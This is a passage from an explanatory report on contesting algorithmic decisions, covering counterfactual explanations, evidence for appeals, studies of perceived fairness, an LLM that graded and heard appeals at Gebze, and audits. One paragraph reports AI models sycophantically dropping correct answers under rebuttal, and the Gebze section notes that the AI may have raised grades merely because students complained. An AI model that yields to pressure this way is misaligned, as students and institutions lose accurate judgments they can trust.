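Huang and Grote also point out that many counterfactuals are true at once, and the institution usually chooses which one to disclose. A rejected job applicant might learn that having a doctorate would have secured an interview, but not that being of a different race would have too, even though only the second fact suggests discrimination.

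Disclosing every relevant counterfactual becomes impractical as the number of traits grows. Changing only a person's race or only their sex might leave the result the same, while changing both reverses it. Two traits therefore require three checks, and ten would require 1,023, even if each trait had only two possible values.

People may also need expert knowledge to use an explanation. In a hypothetical example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts that a man has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The explanation is that the model would not have predicted this if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and too little iron can cause fatigue. But this man has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the link between vegan diets and fatigue does not apply to him. The explanation gives him grounds for a challenge only if he knows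 these medical facts.

Huang and Grote propose letting people ask a model their own "what if" questions, with help from a case worker who knows the field. The number of questions would have to be limited, because unlimited answers could reveal private data or let someone copy the model. Case workers would also cost money, so counterfactual explanations would lose much of their appeal as a cheap option.

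### Evidence that can overturn a result

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that would give an institution good reason to reverse a decision by its own standards.

One ground for challenging an output is that equally good models disagree about it. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose a company could have sold any of ten equally good scoring engines, of which seven would fail an essay and three would pass it. Whether the essay deserves to pass or fail, at least three engines are wrong, so an engine picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this essay. That is a strong reason for a person to read it. But agreement among all ten would not prove the score right, because they could share a fault.

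People may also challenge an output because the input was wrong. If the scanner missed the second page of an essay, the pupil needs only to see what the scoring engine received to find the error. Huang and Grote likewise recommend showing people the data held about them, since a counterfactual explanation would reveal such an error only by chance.

Third, evidence that the system did not use can make a challenge effective. A student accused of cheating can produce drafts, notes or a document's version history, and a patient can mention an old injury. Neither needs to understand the model to do this, so a procedure that lets people add information may help them more than a detailed explanation of the algorithm.

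This account works best when both sides want the right answer, as a school and an honest student normally do. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should provide the evidence when interests conflict. For example, an insurer that saves money by refusing care has little reason to help patients find its mistakes.

Court cases suggest that challenges succeed more often when challengers have access to evidence. Stewart examined 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 ended cases in which they had at least partial access to evidence (93%), but in only one of the 11 in which they had none (9%).

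The gap probably exaggerates the benefit of access. Stewart acknowledges that strong cases are more likely to reach court, and one person did all the coding. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. This made people with better arguments more likely to count as having access, which would raise that group's success rate even if access made no difference.

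### Does a right to appeal make decisions seem fairer?

Even an unsuccessful appeal might make people more willing to accept a decision. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested how appeals affect perceived fairness in an online experiment with 267 people. All of them read that a bank using an algorithm had refused a loan to a fictional customer called Kim. The researchers randomly varied whether:

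- the bank explained the refusal
- an employee checked decisions in which the algorithm had low confidence
- Kim could not appeal, could send objections and new information to the same system, or could ask a different person to decide afresh
- the loan was for a house or a holiday

This produced 24 versions of the story. Participants then rated the fairness of the process and of the information Kim received, on scales from −3 to 3.

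A right to appeal made the process seem fairer, and an explanation made the information seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair the process seemed, and the data were about seven times more likely if it had no effect than if it had one. The two kinds of appeal did not differ significantly in how fair they made the process seem overall.

But participants still did not think that Kim had much say, as these average ratings show.

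| Kim's options | Kim has a voice in the process | Kim can influence the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Objections and new information to the same system | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| A fresh decision by a different person | −0.65 | −1.30 |

The result for oversight seems to conflict with the rash experiment, in which people preferred visits with a clinician present. One likely reason is that the bank employee checked only low-confidence decisions, so participants could not tell whether anyone had looked at Kim's application. A radiologist who reads every scan is a much more visible safeguard. In their written comments, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, so the result does not mean that participants rejected it.

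*Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) reports a second, later study, set in the public sector, in which human intervention did make decisions seem fairer. People's views depended partly on who made the decision and where the data came from. The evidence on appeals is also mixed. Yurrita and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which none of the appeal designs improved perceived fairness.

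All of this concerns perceptions. Nobody in the loan experiment filed an appeal or saw a decision corrected.

### Can an AI hear an appeal against an AI?

At Gebze Technical University in Turkey, an AI tool both graded students' work and handled their appeals. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul, 2025) describes its use in a programming course with 102 registered students in autumn 2024. The tool graded about 850 quiz and exam papers, and students filed 185 appeals through an online form.

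The appeals changed 137 of 185 grades (74%) and raised the average across all 185 from about 22 to 34 out of 100. Students gave mixed opinions in 160 survey responses about the appeals. At the end of the course, 49 students answered a survey about the whole system, and 43 of them (88%) opposed using it again. None expressed confidence in its fairness, although 22 said its feedback had helped them learn.

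The 74% could mean that the first grades were poor and the appeals corrected them, or that the AI changed them just because students complained. The researchers did not report checking the revised grades against a human marker's, so the figures do not show which explanation is right. The review was also not independent, because the AI received its earlier evaluation along with the student's objection.

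AI models sometimes abandon correct answers under pressure. *FIGS* (2026), a study of this tendency, examined 400 exchanges in which a model faced a written rebuttal of its answer, and judged 57 of the replies sycophantic. In other exchanges, the model corrected a wrong answer, which is what an appeal should achieve. A university could test whether a model gives in to pressure alone by submitting confident but baseless appeals against grades that several experts had agreed on.

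A human reviewer would also have changed many grades at Gebze. Two human graders marked the same 30 answers to one exam question, and their average scores were 6.8 and 9.0 points.

AI grading has improved since then, so accuracy alone is no longer a good reason to exclude AI from appeals. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) compared AI marks with those of two human graders for 570 students in a computer vision exam. The best AI set-up had an average error of 1.64 points out of 35, while the two human graders differed from each other by 2.61. But a short instruction to be a strict grader made 14 of 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download) too inaccurate to use, and three of those stopped grading altogether. An institution could make appeals much harder to win by changing a sentence that students never see. Students should at least know that appeals are marked under the same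 instructions as the original work.

Using a different AI model for the appeal makes the review more independent, but the result may depend on which model the institution picks. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), students took exams by chatting with an AI, and a second model regraded the transcripts without seeing the original grades. The two grades matched in 35% of cases, though they were within one grade level in 80%.

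A sensible compromise would let an AI grant an appeal but not finally refuse one. At Gebze, a person would then have had to review the 48 unchanged grades instead of all 185. The university would also need to check a sample of the successful appeals, in case the AI was rewarding persuasive complaints. This arrangement would not be enough for decisions where EU law gives people a right to human intervention. It would suit essays better than scans, because if two similar systems missed a patient's tumour, the patient could be falsely reassured.

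### Who appeals, and who does not

An appeal helps only those who file it. Students at Gebze appealed about 22% of their papers. Refusals in Medicare Advantage are appealed less often, even though a successful appeal there may be worth far more. Low grades explain some of the students' higher rate, but a free online form probably helped too. In Texas, by contrast, a family that asks for a rescore may have to pay a $50 fee.

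A fair correction process can produce unfair outcomes when some groups use it more than others. Suppose an AI system wrongly fails 20 pupils at each of two schools, and every appeal succeeds. If half of the affected families appeal at one school and a tenth at the other, 10 pupils at the first school and 18 at the second keep the wrong result, even though the system made the same number of errors at both.

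People need more than a form to appeal well. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes and asked them to imagine that an algorithm had flagged them for illegal holiday letting. They wanted to know who was responsible, to talk to someone who could help them understand the decision, and to get support from the authority and from others in the same position. A parent with a relative who teaches already has some of this help, while a parent who does not speak the school's language may have none.

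AI could help more people contest decisions. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that the system that explains a government decision could also tell people how to appeal and what evidence would strengthen their case. This would most help people who cannot afford a lawyer. The paper also warns that an agency might produce explanations designed to discourage appeals, which is a reason to have an independent body provide the AI that helps people appeal. Cheap help could also lead to many more appeals, so an institution would need enough reviewers to meet its deadlines.

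Automatic review, such as the Texas rescoring of near misses, avoids unequal use of challenges, but only in the cases its rule covers.

### Collective complaints and audits

Individual appeals are a slow way to find a fault that affects many people. If 1% of the families affected by the Massachusetts fault had appealed, there would have been 14 appeals across 145 districts. Most districts would have seen none, and the rest would probably have treated the errors as isolated. A state office that logged every appeal could have noticed that the same engine had made 14 large errors.

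A collective complaint combines individual cases and can demand a change to the system itself. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 real disputes over AI and algorithms. Individuals usually acted after a clear personal loss, whereas public-interest groups also took up harms spread thinly across many people. Professional associations and unions sometimes acted before any harm had occurred. A teachers' union could therefore challenge a scoring engine without waiting for a family to appeal.

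Institutions often resisted by denying responsibility or harm, defending the algorithm, withholding information, restricting ways to complain, or delaying and making small concessions. Pi and colleagues found that success was often partial or reversible, and they advise campaigners to keep up the pressure after an apparent victory.

Collective action can take days or years. England's students got their calculated A level grades withdrawn within four days, while the lawsuit over nH Predict has lasted three years without a ruling on whether it can cover other patients. The students had all received their results on the same morning and could see that many others were angry. Patients whose scans contain the same error may never find each other, because most do not know about it.

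An audit does not depend on anyone complaining. Suppose Massachusetts had people score 1,000 randomly chosen essays without seeing the engine's scores. The fault affected about 0.19% of essays, so the sample would have had about an 85% chance of including at least one affected essay. But if a fault had affected only 30 pupils at one school, the chance would have been about 4%, and a teacher at that school would be far more likely to notice it.

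Audits can also find errors that nobody has a reason to challenge. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, the regrading suggested the original system had awarded the top grade too generously, which no student would appeal. A state could similarly score every essay with a second engine and have people read those where the two scores differ widely. This would be cheaper than having people read every essay, but it would miss any fault the two engines shared.

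However, an audit does not give the affected person a hearing, and a pupil outside the sample whose score is wrong keeps it unless the auditors trace the fault and search for everyone it affected. Auditors can use appeals to decide where to look. A state could require a wider check whenever two unrelated appeals each change a score by three points or more, starting with essays the same engine scored in the same week as the appealed ones.
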